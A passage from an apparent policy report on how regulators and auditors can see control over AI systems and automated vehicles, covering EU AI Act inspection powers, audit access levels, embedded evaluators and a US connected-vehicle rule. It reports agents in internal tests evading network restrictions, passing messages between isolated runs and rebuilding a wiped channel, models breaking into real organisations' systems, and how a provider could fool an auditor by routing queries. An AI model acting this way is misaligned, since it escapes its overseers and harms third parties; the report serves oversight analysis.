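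Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting the technical documentation that providers have to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a possible systemic risk, the documentation has to explain, where applicable, how the software components feed into one another. This could reveal a filter or a second model that users can't see.

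The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents aren't enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can use its own staff or independent experts, and it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93 it can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

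These are strong powers over policy-setting, and the last is an override. The public learns less from their use than the Commission does, because the Act protects trade secrets and source code that officials obtain and does not require the Commission to publish its requests or the answers.

The Commission's powers also apply to the provider of the model. If the Commission examined the model behind the hotel's reception robot, it could learn how strongly training had disposed the model to obey instructions. It would not find the manager's rule against early check-in or the room list that was 25 minutes old, because those belong to the hotel and its other suppliers.

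### How much access an audit needs

There is some dispute over whether inspectors need the code and the weights or only an interface. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries and read replies will miss too much. They distinguish several levels of access, which the hotel example can illustrate.

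| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could find out about the refused room |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and replies | That the robot usually refuses early guests |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each token | Whether the model came close to granting the room |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, with the freedom to retrain the model | Whether a small change inside the model would alter the refusal |
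| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Who wrote the rule, and what tests the maker ran before release |

They also argue that an auditor who can only send queries cannot study a system's components separately, which makes it hard to find where a decision is made. If she asks the robot for an early room a thousand times and it refuses every time, she cannot tell whether the cause is the model, the manager's instruction or a filter that blocks any reply offering something for free. If she can send the same booking to the model without the instruction, and the model grants the room, she knows that the instruction made the difference. The causal experiments that an operator's engineer can run depend on this kind of access.

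They also argue that query-only tests can mislead. A model may behave well on every question the auditor thinks of and badly on one she doesn't. With the weights, she can compute which small changes to a question would push the model towards a bad answer. She can also briefly retrain a copy to see whether it has abilities that don't normally show in its replies. A provider could defeat the statistical tests that users can run by recognising an auditor's account and using the genuine model to answer her queries, but this would be harder if she could read the routing code.

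Developers object that weights and training methods are valuable secrets, and that each additional person with access raises the risk of a leak. The concern is reasonable, since a company cannot recall copied weights. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can get much of the benefit of access without a copy. She could test the model through an interface that lets her examine its internal activity while the weights stay on the company's server, or she could work on the company's premises under a strict contract, as auditors in other industries do.

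This addresses the objection about leaks better than it addresses a suspicion of cheating. If the company's server runs the tests, the auditor still has to trust that it is testing the model that serves the public. Attestation by the chip could help with that. Even with complete access to the model, the auditor would need the logs to see what the company's staff had typed into a live system.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

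In September 2026 two large developers offered more than the law required. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues still described these as commitments. They propose testing any claim about control by whether it includes a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. A promise of access is only a first step toward meeting this test. The companies would also have to name the evaluators, say when they started, report how many decisions changed after a challenge, and show what happens when an evaluator says no. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators can currently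 look and warn but cannot stop anything. An embedded evaluator may therefore see how a company sets a model's policy, and perhaps who can override it, without being able to override it herself.

Even an employee's access, which is the most an embedded evaluator could hope for, doesn't guarantee that anyone notices a problem. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit two months later. When the company wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

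A deliberate search of the records seems to have helped. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. An outsider who could only query those models would have had almost no chance of finding these cases. An evaluator with access to the transcripts could have run the same scan if she had known what to look for.

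### Rules about who may hold control

California's location rule for remote drivers belongs partly to a different group of laws, which restrict who may have control regardless of how they have used it. The most ambitious is the connected-vehicle rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It bars certain technology from cars sold in the United States if the supplier has specified ties to China or Russia, such as being owned by a Chinese company or subject to Chinese jurisdiction.

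From model year 2027, the rule restricts software that connects a car to outside networks and software that drives an automated car. Restrictions on connection hardware follow with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. Carmakers with the specified ties also cannot sell connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) are exempt, so the rule would not apply to a city bus like the one Ruter tested in the mine.

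An exception for older software shows that the Commerce Department was worried about suppliers' continuing control over cars. Code that a Chinese or Russian supplier finished before 17 March 2026 can stay in use, provided that no such supplier maintains or alters it afterwards. The finished code may contain faults or even a hidden function, but its supplier can no longer change how the car behaves by sending updates. In the terms used for the hotel, the exception allows policy that a supplier has already set but stops the supplier from setting more.

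The department argued that Chinese and Russian law can compel companies to cooperate with the state, and that access to a car's connection or driving software could be used to collect data or interfere with the car. It did not claim to have found anyone controlling American cars from China. Ruter's bus test illustrates why a regulator might not wait for such proof. An override that nobody has used leaves no trace, so the first clear evidence of it would be many vehicles stopped in the street.

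The same reasoning makes the rule blunt. It excludes suppliers with a prohibited owner, even honest ones. It does nothing about a careless supplier with a permitted owner, even though an intruder could take over that supplier's update server. When a carmaker replaces a Chinese supplier with a Korean or American one, the new supplier can still send the same kinds of update, and the driver is no better able to see them. The rule also does not cover people who give advice, so it does not apply to an assistant in Manila.

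### What each tool shows about control

The tools differ most in which of the three kinds of control they bring to light.

| Tool | Momentary choice | Policy-setting | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's reports | Cases where a person had to drive or fetch a stuck car, but not ordinary advice | Very little | How fast crews and staff responded when a car had to be moved |
| Inspection by the European Commission | Only if it obtains logs of particular replies | Documents, code and tests of the model | The Commission can itself restrict or withdraw a model |
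| Embedded evaluators | Potentially, if their access includes live logs | Potentially the fullest view, including internal decisions | They may learn who can stop a model, but cannot stop it themselves |
| Connected-vehicle rule | Nothing | Suppliers' ownership and ties, not what their software does | Nothing about its use, but fewer parties could hold it |

Momentary choice is the least visible in all four rows, although the companies and their critics argue about it most. California could narrow this gap easily, because every question and answer already passes through Waymo's server. The company could count the requests, the answers that arrived in time, and the answers that changed the car's plan. The last count would need some care, because the software would have to record the car's plan before reading the answer.

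The clearest official view of a single choice so far came from the NTSB's investigation of the Austin school bus case, not from any of these tools. The NTSB obtained the question the car sent and the assistant's answer. It could ask for that exchange because it was investigating a known incident. Austin's schools had noticed the cars passing their buses and complained. If an assistant's wrong answer sends a car past an empty crossing at three in the morning, nobody complains, and under the present rules no regulator would hear of it.
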